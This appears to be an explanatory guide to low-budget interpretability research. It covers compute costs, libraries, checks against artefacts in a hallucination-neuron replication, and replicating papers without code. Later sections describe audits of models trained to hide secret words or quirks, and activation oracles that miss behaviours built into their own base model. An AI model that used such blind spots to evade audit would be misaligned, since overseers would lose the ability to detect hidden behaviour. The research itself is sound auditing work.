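Free Colab sessions are enough for the first project, but they have limits. According to Hivenet, a free notebook can run for at most 12 hours, and Google doesn't guarantee a GPU or a specific GPU model. UW-Madison Data Science's *Google Colab* describes the free version as often sufficient for teaching, tutorials and light experiments, and recommends a paid plan for students and researchers who use Colab regularly.

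Researchers can avoid the cost of training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by using a pretrained one. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides SAEs for Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope 2 provides them for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, hosts an SAE with about 65,000 features for layer 32 of Qwen3-32B. Users can also steer models and trace circuits in the browser, or download exports to work on their own machines.

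The directions' labels need checking. On Neuronpedia, a Gemini model labelled direction 8970 of the Qwen3-32B set "clamping", but the output tokens that the direction promotes most include "alore", "inator" and "ernet", none of which is obviously related to clamping. The label could still fit the passages that activate the direction, so a user should read those before relying on the label.

For large models, the most useful free service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which is used with the nnsight library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, called deferred remote execution. The user writes ordinary code in PyTorch, the library in which most open models run, for example to read the residual stream at layer 40 and add a vector to it. nnsight collects these operations in an "intervention graph" instead of executing each line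 immediately, then sends the graph to NDIF. The server applies it to a model that is already loaded and shared among many users, so nobody has to download 810 GB or rent eight GPUs.

An NDIF account and key are free, and the service runs on Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and an image generator, and there NDIF says users can have models deployed on demand. NDIF also mentions smaller Llama 3.1 models and some of DeepSeek's R1 models. None of these models dates from 2026. NDIF's status page has the full list and is worth checking before writing any code to study a newer model such as Kimi K3.

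Grants are the most flexible option because researchers can use the money to run any model they can download. BlueDot Impact's first rapid grants averaged about $650, which would have covered the week on an A100. In mid-2025 Runpod offered start-ups and machine-learning researchers up to $25,000 in free credits. The full amount would pay for about 30 days of the eight-card node at November's prices, but the offer may have lapsed.

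### Choosing a library

The main libraries all let users read and overwrite activations. They differ in convenience, in the size of model they can handle, and in whether the values they return match the original model's.

| Tool | What it exposes | Effect on the model's numbers | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | Input and output of any named part | None | Whatever the local cards hold |
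| TransformerLens | Almost every activation, under the same names for every model | Rewrites some weights by default | Up to about 9 billion parameters, on Nanda's advice |
| nnsight | Activations, gradients and parameters of any PyTorch model | None when run locally | Local cards, or up to 405 billion through NDIF |
| NNterp | Common techniques, standardised across model designs | Should match nnsight | Same as nnsight |

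Hooks are small functions that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the model runs. They need no extra library, but each family of models names its parts differently, so code for Llama may not run on GPT-2. TransformerLens solves this by giving every model the same layout. NNterp does a similar job on top of nnsight, and the same project has a browser tool called Workbench for quick exploration and teaching, according to the *NDIF* abstract. NDIF also splits the weights of models too large for one GPU across several, so users don't have to.

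TransformerLens changes GPT-2's weights when it loads the model with the default settings, which is easy to overlook. It merges some scaling weights into the matrices that follow them and subtracts the mean from whatever each component writes to the residual stream. These changes make the internals easier to analyse and leave the next-token probabilities the same, apart from rounding. But the resulting residual-stream vectors differ from those that hooks or nnsight would return, so an SAE trained on one set may fit the other badly. An alternative loading function leaves the weights unchanged.

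Researchers can check any library in minutes by running ten prompts through it and through the developer's own version of the model, then comparing the probabilities and a few saved vectors. With a remote service, the comparison also shows whether the server is running a quantised copy.

### Where little compute is enough

Nanda said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that people can easily get started in interpretability "without much compute" and that a free Colab notebook is enough for fast feedback. He was talking about learning the subject. Whether the claim also holds for research depends on the method, and a rough calculation shows where it fails.

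Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second, less than half its rated peak, it can run Qwen3-32B on two thousand 20-token sentences in about six seconds, which is less time than it takes to load the model. A researcher can then fit the probe on a laptop. Real code often runs much slower than the card allows, but even if the run took ten minutes, the cost would be negligible.

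Steering is slower because the model generates text one token at a time. Even at a modest 300 tokens a second, an A100 would generate the 10,000 answers above, at 200 tokens each, in less than two hours. That costs about $4, compared with $50 for the judge.

Circuit studies, which trace how particular components produce an answer, are also cheap on models of this size. Suppose a researcher patches each of the 64 attention heads in each of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, at every position of a 15-token sentence, for 100 pairs of sentences. This takes about 6 million runs, which an H100 could finish in roughly four hours for $18. The same experiment on Llama 3.1 405B would take the eight-card node about 25 hours and cost about $900, because the larger model has more heads and layers as well as more parameters. Researchers can avoid most of these runs by estimating each patch's effect with gradients,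 at some loss of accuracy, and then patching only the heads that look important.

Training an SAE for one layer is affordable, but covering a whole model gets expensive. An SAE with 65,000 directions for the middle layer of Qwen3-32B, trained on a billion tokens, would cost around $110 in H100 time if no runs failed. Training one for each of the 64 layers would cost about $1,000. Most serious studies also vary how many directions may be active at once. They repeat the training from different random starting points (seeds) too, since two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different directions. Using four settings and three seeds brings the total to nearly $10,000, before any failed runs. Saving the activations from all 64 layers instead of recomputing them would take 655 terabytes, or about $33,000 a month at Runpod's rate.

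Repeating the training of the language model itself costs even more. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a small model with 1.4 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens needs 1,750 hours on an H100, or about $7,700. Training it with five different random seeds would cost about $38,000. Few individuals can pay that to find out whether an internal mechanism appears in every run or only in the one they studied, so developers help outside researchers a great deal when they release several runs of the same model.

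A student may not be able to afford even to read activations from the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. Eight B300s would hold it, but they would cost $1,726 a day, which leaves little money for the failed runs and changes of plan that make up much of a first project.

One response is to look for questions that don't need scale. *The Independent AI Researcher in 2026*, a blog post by rolandnsharp (2026) co-written with Claude, describes training a language model with 1.25 million parameters on an ordinary processor in 30 minutes. It names GPU memory as the main obstacle for people working alone and argues that very small models are underexplored. That may be right, but the model's sample output is barely grammatical, and the earlier objection to generalising from GPT-2 applies even more strongly to a model this small.

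Published studies reflect the habit of choosing affordable models. *NDIF* surveyed 184 recent interpretability studies and found a 40% gap between the models they commonly analysed and the leading systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The project offers remote access to large models, so it has an interest in a wide gap, and test scores are only a rough measure of whether two models work alike inside. Still, the gap is consistent with the prices researchers face. A probe costs almost nothing on a model of any size if someone else is hosting it, but a researcher who has to rent the hardware has a good reason to stop at the largest model that fits on one GPU.

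## Running an audit and ruling out artefacts

An interpretability audit examines a model's internals to answer a stated question, such as whether a certain set of neurons makes the model invent facts. Getting a promising number is usually quick, and most of the work is checking whether it reflects the model or the way it was measured.

One student project went through nearly every stage of this process in public. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons can predict when it will hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. Amplifying those neurons also seemed to make models over-compliant. They more often accepted false premises, dropped correct answers when challenged and followed harmful instructions. In early 2026, Hugo Nguyen tried to rebuild the result for a BlueDot project on Gemma 3 4B, one of the six models in the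 original paper. According to Nguyen's *Week 2* (2026), the paper came without code, so this was a replication, which has its own difficulties, covered in the next section.

### State a claim that could fail

"These neurons are involved in hallucination" is too vague to test, because almost any neuron correlates a little with almost anything. The original finding contains at least three separate claims. The detection claim is that the neurons' activations predict false answers. The causal claim is that changing the activations changes what the model does. The localisation claim is that the effect is specific to these neurons. A researcher who doesn't separate the three can easily present evidence for one as evidence for another. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, also tested Gemma 3 4B and found good support for detection, some for causation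 and very little for localisation.

It helps to write the claim down with a number before running anything, for example that tripling the neurons' activations raises compliance by at least three percentage points more than tripling those of the same number of random neurons. Researchers usually notice that a claim was too vague afterwards, when every result seems to fit it. Gao and colleagues predicted that compliance would rise as they amplified the neurons. When some of the curves dipped, they suggested that strong amplification had pushed the model outside its normal range. That may be correct, but it makes the prediction hard to refute.

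### Build contrasting inputs and set some aside

The inputs should differ in the property under study and in as little else as possible. Gao and colleagues asked each model trivia questions, sampled ten answers to each, and kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. This gave them 1,000 of each kind. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that held the actual answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" wouldn't dilute the signal. For each neuron and token they calculated:

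contribution = size of what the neuron adds ÷ size of what its whole MLP adds

They averaged this over the answer tokens. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, so each answer became a list of 348,160 numbers.

The usual failure at this step is an unintended difference between the two groups. Nguyen found that contributions averaged over the whole response, instead of the answer tokens alone, tracked the response's length 3.7 to 16 times more strongly than its truthfulness. A classifier trained on such data could do well by using length instead of truthfulness. Training a second classifier on length alone would expose the problem, as would comparing only responses of similar length.

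Subject matter is harder to rule out. The questions a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure topics, so a classifier might detect unfamiliar topics instead of false answers. Nguyen's results are compatible with this. Of the project's final 38 neurons, 18 are in the first 11 layers, which Nguyen's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* describes as a possible sign of early cues about confidence or familiarity.

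The researcher should set the test data aside before making any choices, and split the data by question so that no question appears in both the training and test sets. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising questions, and its score will drop on new ones. Nguyen found that some questions did appear in both sets. The classifier was right 77.7% of the time on that test set and 76.5% of the time on 780 answers to new questions (95% confidence interval 73.6% to 79.5%). The overlap had added only about one point, and the result was real, since guessing would have scored about 50%.

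A test set also loses its value if the researcher uses it to make choices. If someone tries 20 layers and reports the best test score, that score reflects luck as well as how informative the layer is, so they need a third set of questions for the final measurement.

### Find the candidate neurons

With 348,160 numbers for each answer and only about 2,000 answers, an ordinary classifier could fit the training data perfectly by chance. Gao and colleagues therefore used logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds a cost for every weight (w):

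training loss = prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …)

The penalty drives most of the classifier's weights to zero. The researcher chooses its strength, λ, usually by setting the inverse, C. A lower C therefore means a stronger penalty and fewer neurons with nonzero weights. At C = 1, Nguyen's classifier gave 38 neurons a positive weight, meaning more activity in them predicted a false answer.

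Neuron 4288 in layer 20 had the largest weight, 12.17, which was 1.65 times the next largest. This suggested that it might be central to hallucination. Nguyen's *Neuron 4288* describes six checks, and none of them supported the idea. Used alone, the neuron had an AUC of 0.590, while a neuron in layer 13 reached 0.703. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random false answer above a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Neuron 4288 was the largest contributor in only 7.4% of examples, below the 30% threshold Nguyen had set for a dominant neuron. Removing it lowered the classifier's accuracy by one point. When Nguyen lowered C to 0.3, the neuron disappeared from the list and the classifier still scored 69.5%. At C = 3, the neuron ranked fifth.

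An L1 penalty can produce this kind of artefact when several neurons carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 4 from them. The L1 penalty is 4 whether one neuron takes all the weight or each takes 2, so the software may load everything onto one neuron more or less arbitrarily. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, would be 16 for the first arrangement and 8 for the second, so it favours sharing the weight. In Nguyen's case, the evidence that neuron 4288 is ordinary is stronger than the evidence that this effect explains its weight. Its highest reported correlation with another neuron was only 0.49.

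The rest of the list is unstable too. At C = 3 the classifier selected 219 neurons and its accuracy rose to 80.5%, so the count of 38 depends on the choice of C. The original paper's figures imply about 35 neurons for this model. Cavus and colleagues, who labelled the answers somewhat differently, got 9 or 10 from the same trivia dataset.

Cavus and colleagues recommend three inexpensive checks on any such list, and ran them on three question sets:

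- **Look for near-duplicates.** Of the 22 neurons they selected in total, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had left out.
- **Refit on resampled data.** They divided the number of neurons that two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the question set, where they suggest at least 0.7.
- **Refit with an L2 penalty.** At most a quarter of the original neurons were still among the top-ranked ones, and on one question set none were.

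They admit that their thresholds are rules of thumb, but a list that fails all three is poor evidence for localisation, even if it predicts well. The audit of neurons in Qwen3-32B, discussed later, raises the same problem.

### Intervene and read the outputs

To test the causal claim, the researcher changes the candidate neurons' activations while the model runs. Gao and colleagues multiplied each activation by a factor, α, between 0 and 3. A factor of 0 turns the neuron off, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 3 triples its activation.

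Nguyen tried this on FaithEval, which asks the model questions about passages containing false information. An answer that follows the passage counts as compliance. Compliance rose from 64.2% with the neurons off to 70.5% at α = 3, an increase of 6.3 points with an interval of 4.2 to 8.5. Of the 1,000 questions, the model complied on 600 at every setting and on 262 at none, so the whole effect came from the other 138.

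Features that detect hallucination well don't necessarily control the model's behaviour. Nguyen also found SAE features that detected hallucination with an AUC of 0.848, about the same as the neurons' 0.843. Changing those features moved compliance by less than 0.2 points per unit of α, compared with 2.1 for the neurons.

Mistakes at this stage often come from the program or model that scores the outputs. With a second version of the FaithEval prompt, compliance seemed to fall to 63.6% at α = 3. The prompt asked for the text of the answer, but the scoring program looked for a letter from A to D. As α rose, the model answered with a letter less often, and the number of answers the program couldn't parse rose from 9 to 150. Matching the answer text with hand-written rules recovered 140 of these and raised measured compliance to 72.1%. Counting the unparseable answers at each setting is enough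 to reveal this problem.

The more serious error was in the test on harmful requests. Gao and colleagues had limited answers on this test to 256 tokens, and Nguyen at first copied the limit. On 500 prompts, harmful compliance rose by 6.2 points between α = 0 and α = 3, with an interval of 2.4 to 10.0. Nguyen then read some borderline answers at full length. Many opened with 150 to 250 tokens of ethical disclaimers before giving the harmful content. GPT-4o, which judged the truncated answers, had marked these safe because of the disclaimers.

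A cut like this can create a false trend if the disclaimers get shorter as α rises. For example, if 150 of the 500 answers are harmful at both α = 0 and α = 3, but the cut hides 60 of them at α = 0 and only 30 at α = 3, the judge counts 90 and then 120. Harmful compliance then appears to rise by six percentage points. In Nguyen's data, every answer at α = 0 was longer than 256 tokens, with a median of 1,238, and the disclaimers were longest at that setting.

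Nguyen reran the test with a limit of 5,000 tokens, which no answer reached. Harmful compliance rose from 152 answers to 167, an increase of 3.0 points with an interval of −1.2 to 7.2. Nguyen's conclusion that the original effect was false is too strong, because the new interval still includes the original 6.2 points. The rerun shows that the evidence for an effect is weak, and the disclaimers give a good reason to distrust the first figure. A cleaner test would cut the long answers at 256 tokens and have the same judge score both versions, so that only the cut differs.

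Nguyen's later work makes the result even less certain. In April, two versions of an automated judge scored the same outputs. With one, the measured rise was 2.30 points per unit of α, with an interval that excluded zero. With the other, it was 0.46, with an interval that included zero. The second version also graded severity, and on that measure the answers got worse as α rose. So the claim that the effect vanished depends on the judge. Before relying on any judge, a researcher should label a sample of outputs by hand at every setting. When Nguyen did this in March for 25 prompts, 10 of GPT-4o's 11 errors were harmful answers marked safe, and its agreement with the human labels was lowest at α = 0.

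### Compare with random neurons and directions

Changing any part of a model may change its output, so the researcher has to repeat the intervention on parts chosen at random. Nguyen did this on FaithEval with eight random sets of 38 neurons. Compliance changed by 0.02 points per unit of α, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.16, compared with 2.09 for the selected neurons. This took 56,000 extra answers, or 7,000 for each random set, which is practical when each answer is a single letter.

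This is the best evidence in the project, though Nguyen overstates it by saying it definitively rules out a generic disturbance. Equal numbers of neurons don't guarantee an equal disturbance, because many neurons add very little to the residual stream and tripling their contribution has hardly any effect. A stricter control would use random neurons whose combined contribution matches that of the selected ones.

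For steering, the equivalent is a random direction of equal size. The researcher draws a random vector and rescales it to the length of the steering vector:

control = random vector × (length of steering vector ÷ length of random vector)

Even a random vector may be too weak a control. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, point out that it may lie mostly in directions that the later layers ignore. They prefer to use the difference between the model's activations at two random token positions, because it probably lies in the part of the space that the model uses. A researcher could run both controls, since neither takes much compute.

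Random controls matter for detection as well. In the original paper, a classifier built on the selected neurons of Gemma 3 4B scored 76.9% on trivia, compared with 62.0% for one built on the same number of random neurons, so random neurons provided nearly half of the improvement over guessing. On questions about invented things, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B scored lower with the selected neurons (43.1%) than with random ones (50.6%), although Gao and colleagues write that their neurons did better across all models and settings.

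### Compare with a simple baseline

A method that uses a model's internals can work and still be pointless if a simpler method works better. A good baseline for a hallucination detector would be the probability the model assigned to its own answer. For steering, the obvious baseline is prompting the model for the desired behaviour.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark from Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford, made the second comparison systematically. It tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answers while still following the user's instruction. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. SAEs also did poorly at detecting concepts, where subtracting one group's average activation from another's worked better.

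Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly unfair to SAEs. An SAE has thousands of features, and the result depends on which one the researcher picks for each concept and whether its label is right. Using a supervised procedure to select and label features, they got SAEs close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. This suggests that many useful features were already in the SAEs but poorly labelled. But the main attraction of SAEs was that they need no labelled examples, and the supervised procedure does need them. Prompting had also beaten fine-tuning, so LoRA was not the strongest baseline.

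The baseline should depend on the claim. Anyone who claims that a steering vector is a practical way to control a model has to show that it outperforms prompting. The vector doesn't have to meet that standard if it is used to learn how the model works, but the random controls still apply.

### Run the method on an untrained network

If a method finds meaningful structure in an untrained network, that structure can't be evidence of learning. Researchers working with probes recognised this years ago, and it also applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

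In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They scored the SAEs with a standard method, in which a language model receives a feature's label and new passages with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

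On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. An untrained network can score well because it turns the same token into much the same vector each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "bank", and a judge can easily describe and recognise it. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

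The trained and random networks did differ in other ways. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random models responded to only one or a few. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks better when the models were small, and earlier work on chess-playing models found a clear difference. SAEs may well find learned concepts, but a high average score is not good evidence that a particular SAE has done so. A student who reports such a score should also train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model, which roughly doubles the compute, and check how many different tokens activate each feature.

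### Repeat with new seeds, prompts and models

The last step is to vary everything that shouldn't affect the result. Rerunning the experiment with new random seeds shows how much of the result is due to chance, and using new prompts shows whether it depends on the wording, as it did in the FaithEval scoring problem. Nguyen has so far tested only one model and hasn't checked whether tripling the neurons' activations damages the model's general abilities. If it does, the increase in compliance may be a side effect of that damage.

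Cavus and colleagues repeated the neuron selection on trivia, biomedical and general web questions. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, but the biomedical and web lists shared none. A classifier trained on web questions still had an AUC of 0.809 on biomedical ones. These results support the claim that the signal can be detected across subjects, but count against the claim that it is localised in a fixed set of neurons.

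Cavus and colleagues' causal result is weaker than they suggest. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and doubling their activations lowered it to 49.0%. If these neurons cause hallucination, we might expect switching them off to make answers more accurate. A small loss from both interventions looks at least as much like general damage, which they say they can't exclude. Their claim to have exceeded the original detection results also relies on comparing two different measures, their AUC's margin over guessing and the original paper's margin in accuracy over random neurons.

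### Audits of models with a known secret

An audit of an ordinary model is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore practise on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have an unusual behaviour. The auditor tries to discover the behaviour without seeing the training data.

Minder and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, took the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the versions at each position. They examined the resulting vectors mainly by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model name the nearest word, and by steering the model with them. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the words included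 "culinary", and the steered model wrote recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

They applied the lens to 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts, some to give bad advice, some to hide a secret word and one to favour cats. An agent running on GPT-5 received the results, could send five prompts to the models, and then had to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. The agent identified at least the broad purpose, a grade of 2 or more, for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent scored 4 or more for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%.

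The chat-only agent is a fair simple baseline, and the lens beat it easily. Minder and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, as they think the test was too easy. Every document in such a training set is about the same subject, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. When they removed the difference vector from the altered models, predictions got worse on the special training data but, in two of three models, better on ordinary text, which is a typical sign of overfitting.

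Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces sharply, even at one part to ten. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2. In the smallest Llama model the mixture also weakened the false beliefs, so there may have been less to find, but the beliefs weakened much less in the other two models. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into an assistant left almost no readable trace. The lens is therefore a good way to find out what a narrowly trained model was trained on. Its success is little evidence that it would find a behaviour that a developer had introduced, deliberately or not, during months of varied training.

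The lens also needs a copy of the model from before the special training. A group extending a LASR Labs project tested how much a similar requirement matters for activation oracles. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes these as language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Developers usually build the oracle from a clean model and then use it to audit altered versions of that model. Someone auditing a newly released model may have no clean version, because the unwanted behaviour could have developed gradually or during pretraining.

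For *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* (August 2026), Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues built oracles from models that already had the behaviour. They used two sets of OLMo-2 models with about a billion parameters, each set containing seven models altered by different training methods. The behaviour was a preference for Italian food in one set and a fixation on military submarines in the other. The auditors used prompts that mentioned neither subject. The table gives the approximate detection rates that MINT Research, in *Activation oracles miss the quirk built into their own base model*, read from the study's charts. In these tests the oracle received the difference between the audited model's activations and those of the model it was built from.

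| Oracle built from | Italian-food models | Submarine models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Italian-food model | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Submarine model | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Each altered oracle failed on the behaviour it had started with but did about as well as the clean one on the other set, so the alteration hadn't ruined it in general. The pattern was the same when the oracles received raw activations instead of differences, although even the clean one's detection rate was then only about 0.23.

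The group repeated the test on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that each hid a secret word. With prompts that asked for hints, a clean oracle recovered 38.8% of the words, while an oracle built from the model hiding the word recovered 21.6%. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes the same failure in a similar experiment and adds that the word was present in the model.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the cause is how an oracle is trained, which is by answering questions about the text that produced the activations. If every training example contains a trace of Italian food and no correct answer mentions it, the oracle learns to ignore that trace. They offer this as an intuition and haven't tested it directly. They also chose the worst case, in which the starting model shows the behaviour at full strength, so an oracle built from an early checkpoint might do better.

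Oracles may have a broader weakness. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of their apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs nearby text from the activations and paraphrases it. On three tasks where this couldn't help, such as predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it, oracles performed at or near chance.

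Outsiders should therefore test any auditing tool under the conditions in which they will use it. If no clean earlier version of the model exists, they should not rely on the tool's published score with one. Manifund's *Surrogate base model for mechanistic interpretability*, a funding proposal for follow-up work, notes that other methods, including steering with activation differences, also assume that such a version is available.

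### Potts's defence of the field

Results like these have led some people to say that interpretability's methods are in crisis. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues argued that the plan to reverse-engineer whole models had made too little progress and that researchers should pursue more practical goals. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who helped create AxBench, disagrees that the methods are in crisis, although he has been among the harshest critics of SAEs.

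Potts argues that interpretability researchers worry about their methods more than researchers in any other area of AI, and that this makes the field look worse than it is. Researchers who work on post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, have also had embarrassing reports, including supposed breakthroughs that came from test questions in the training data, but they carried on without declaring a crisis. He accepts that interpretability researchers are still working out their goals, but he thinks four years was far too short to judge a plan as ambitious as reverse-engineering a large model.

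He also thinks the field misread the evidence about SAEs twice. It adopted them in 2024 with little experimental support, and then many people lost faith in all of interpretability when SAEs disappointed. He compares this to giving up on carpentry because jigsaws are only good for cutting curves. He proposes comparing methods on shared benchmarks, which he says a small team can build in a few months, and including random baselines. He concedes that powerful methods can find structure in random networks, and considers generalisation the best protection because such structure tends not to carry over to new cases.

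Much of the evidence above supports him. Nguyen found a misleading neuron, a faulty scoring program and a harmful cut-off in about ten days, using ordinary checks and one small model. AxBench was useful as a benchmark because it exposed a weakness and gave Jørgensen and Hansen a definite score to improve on. The field is not obviously in crisis if a student can correct a published measurement this quickly.

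The comparison with post-training is less convincing. An unreliable method is still unreliable when other fields are complacent about theirs. People who build assistants can at least see whether users like the product, but auditors looking for hidden behaviour in a model often get no such feedback, so their errors can go uncorrected for much longer.

Generalisation is also a weaker safeguard than Potts suggests. The hallucination classifiers worked on new subjects, but the localisation claim still failed. Activation oracles also generalised, reading altered models they had not been trained on. However, each of those models had a clean ancestor, so the test couldn't show how much the oracles depended on it.

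## Reproducing a result when the code was not released

Nguyen worked from a written description of the hallucination study because Gao and colleagues hadn't published code with it. Anyone working from a description has to guess the details it leaves out, and a wrong guess can produce a null result even if the original claim is true.

### What papers leave out

Suppose a small lab reports that subtracting one direction at layer 14 of Model A cuts refusals from 95% of harmful requests to 10%, but publishes only that description and no code. The description leaves at least eight choices open, and each can change the result.

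The replicator needs the exact prompts, including the chat template, which is the text that software wraps around a user's message to mark who is speaking. Without the template, a chat model may treat a harmful request as the start of a document and continue it. The model then rarely refuses, so ablating the refusal direction can barely lower the refusal rate. Some templates also insert a default system prompt or today's date, so two people can type the same request and send the model different text.

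The lab averaged activations at one token, which may have been the last word of the request or the last token of the template, just before the model starts its answer. The token position matters because these two choices can give quite different directions.

Layer numbers are ambiguous because some libraries count from zero. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, entry 14 in the list of hidden states is the output of the fourteenth layer, since entry 0 holds the embeddings. In TransformerLens, block 14 is the fifteenth layer. Juliushanhanhan's *Llama-3-8B SAEs (layer 25, Post-MLP Residual Stream)* describes an SAE trained on the 25th layer, but it also gives the TransformerLens hook name, "blocks.25.hook_resid_post", which makes clear that the layer is the twenty-sixth. Pesjak's blog post about an SAE for Llama 3.2 3B gives the layer only as "around layer 15 or 16", so a reader would have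 to try both.

The scale of the vector can matter even more. Suppose the direction has a length of 20 when the lab first computes it, and the residual stream has a typical length of 80. A strength of 4 then means a change of length 80 if the lab used the direction as it was, or of length 4 if it first rescaled the direction to length 1. The larger change would probably wreck the model's output, and the smaller one might do nothing. The same problem affects experiments that remove a direction completely:

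new activation = old activation − (old activation · direction) × direction

The dot is the dot product, and the formula works only if the direction has length 1. If the direction has length 20, the formula subtracts 400 times the correct amount.

Numerical precision usually matters less for an effect this large, but when two candidates for the next token have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the model outputs, and with it the rest of the answer.

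Sampling settings can greatly change the measured refusal rate. Suppose the steered model refuses a request 30% of the time. If the lab took one answer per request and always chose the most likely token, it might record no refusal. If it sampled ten answers and counted the request as refused when any of them was a refusal, it would record a refusal with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

The refusal rate depends on how the judge's rubric defines a refusal. A program that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" will count gibberish as compliance, so a vector that merely breaks the model would appear to remove refusal. The rate also depends on whether incoherent answers are excluded. If 60 of 100 answers are incoherent, 30 comply and 10 refuse, the refusal rate is 10% of all answers but 25% of the coherent ones. The lab may also have dropped runs that crashed, or reported the best of five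 random seeds.

Circuit studies involve further choices. A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly does one task, and researchers test it by disabling everything else and checking whether the model still gives its usual answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in such a test. For example, the researcher can replace an activation with zero, its average or its value on another prompt, at every token position or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same combination of the six choices.

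Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's score can depend heavily on how it is tested, including whether the test disables whole components or only the connections between them. Their main example is the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The researchers who discovered it described it as a set of connections but tested it by disabling whole components. A replicator who gets a lower score than the original paper may therefore have found the right circuit but tested it differently.

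### How often rebuilding works

The best-known count of successful reproductions is from outside interpretability. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as replicated if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, allowing for some differences in exact numbers. He replicated 162 papers, or 63.5%.

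Raff emailed authors about 50 of the papers he tried to replicate. He replicated 22 of the 26 papers for which he got a reply, but only one of the other 24. The 50 papers were probably harder than average, since he replicated 46% of them and 68% of the other 205. The replies may not explain the whole difference, because authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, and Raff admits that a reply may have made him try harder. Still, the difference is large enough that writing to authors is clearly worthwhile.

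Raff found that papers were easier to replicate when they gave their hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses by hand. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference, but Raff never used that code. His result suggests that people who publish code don't write better descriptions than people who don't. The problems he remembered most were ambiguous notation, missing steps, gradients he had to derive himself, and missing "minor" details that turned out to matter.

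One man made all of these attempts, on topics that interested him and mostly on algorithms, where the target is often a performance score. He never replicated a paper that needed a computing cluster, and one success took him four and a half years on and off. So 63.5% is a poor estimate of a student's chance of replicating a steering paper in a month. He also rarely suspected that a paper he couldn't replicate was false, and that observation probably carries over better.

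### A working order

Collecting every detail the authors gave takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it first. This includes details in appendices, figure captions, earlier papers by the same group and replies to comments. The replicator can then list each setting in a sheet as stated, inferred or unknown. The inferred settings need rechecking, since it is easy to forget after a week of coding that they were guesses.

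The next step, before renting a GPU, is to write to the authors. Narrow questions are easier to answer than a request for "the details". The replicator could ask whether layer 14 counts from zero and which token the averages came from, and request the steering vector and twenty raw outputs. Once the replicator has the vector, most questions about how the lab computed it no longer matter.

Then the replicator tries to match an intermediate number. In the refusal example, the unsteered model should refuse about 95% of the requests. If it refuses 70%, the prompts, the template or the judge must differ from the lab's, and steering results will mean little until the replicator finds out which. The replicator can also check the length of the vector and the number of prompts left after filtering. Each check takes minutes and, unlike a failed final result, a mismatch points to a specific part of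 the set-up.

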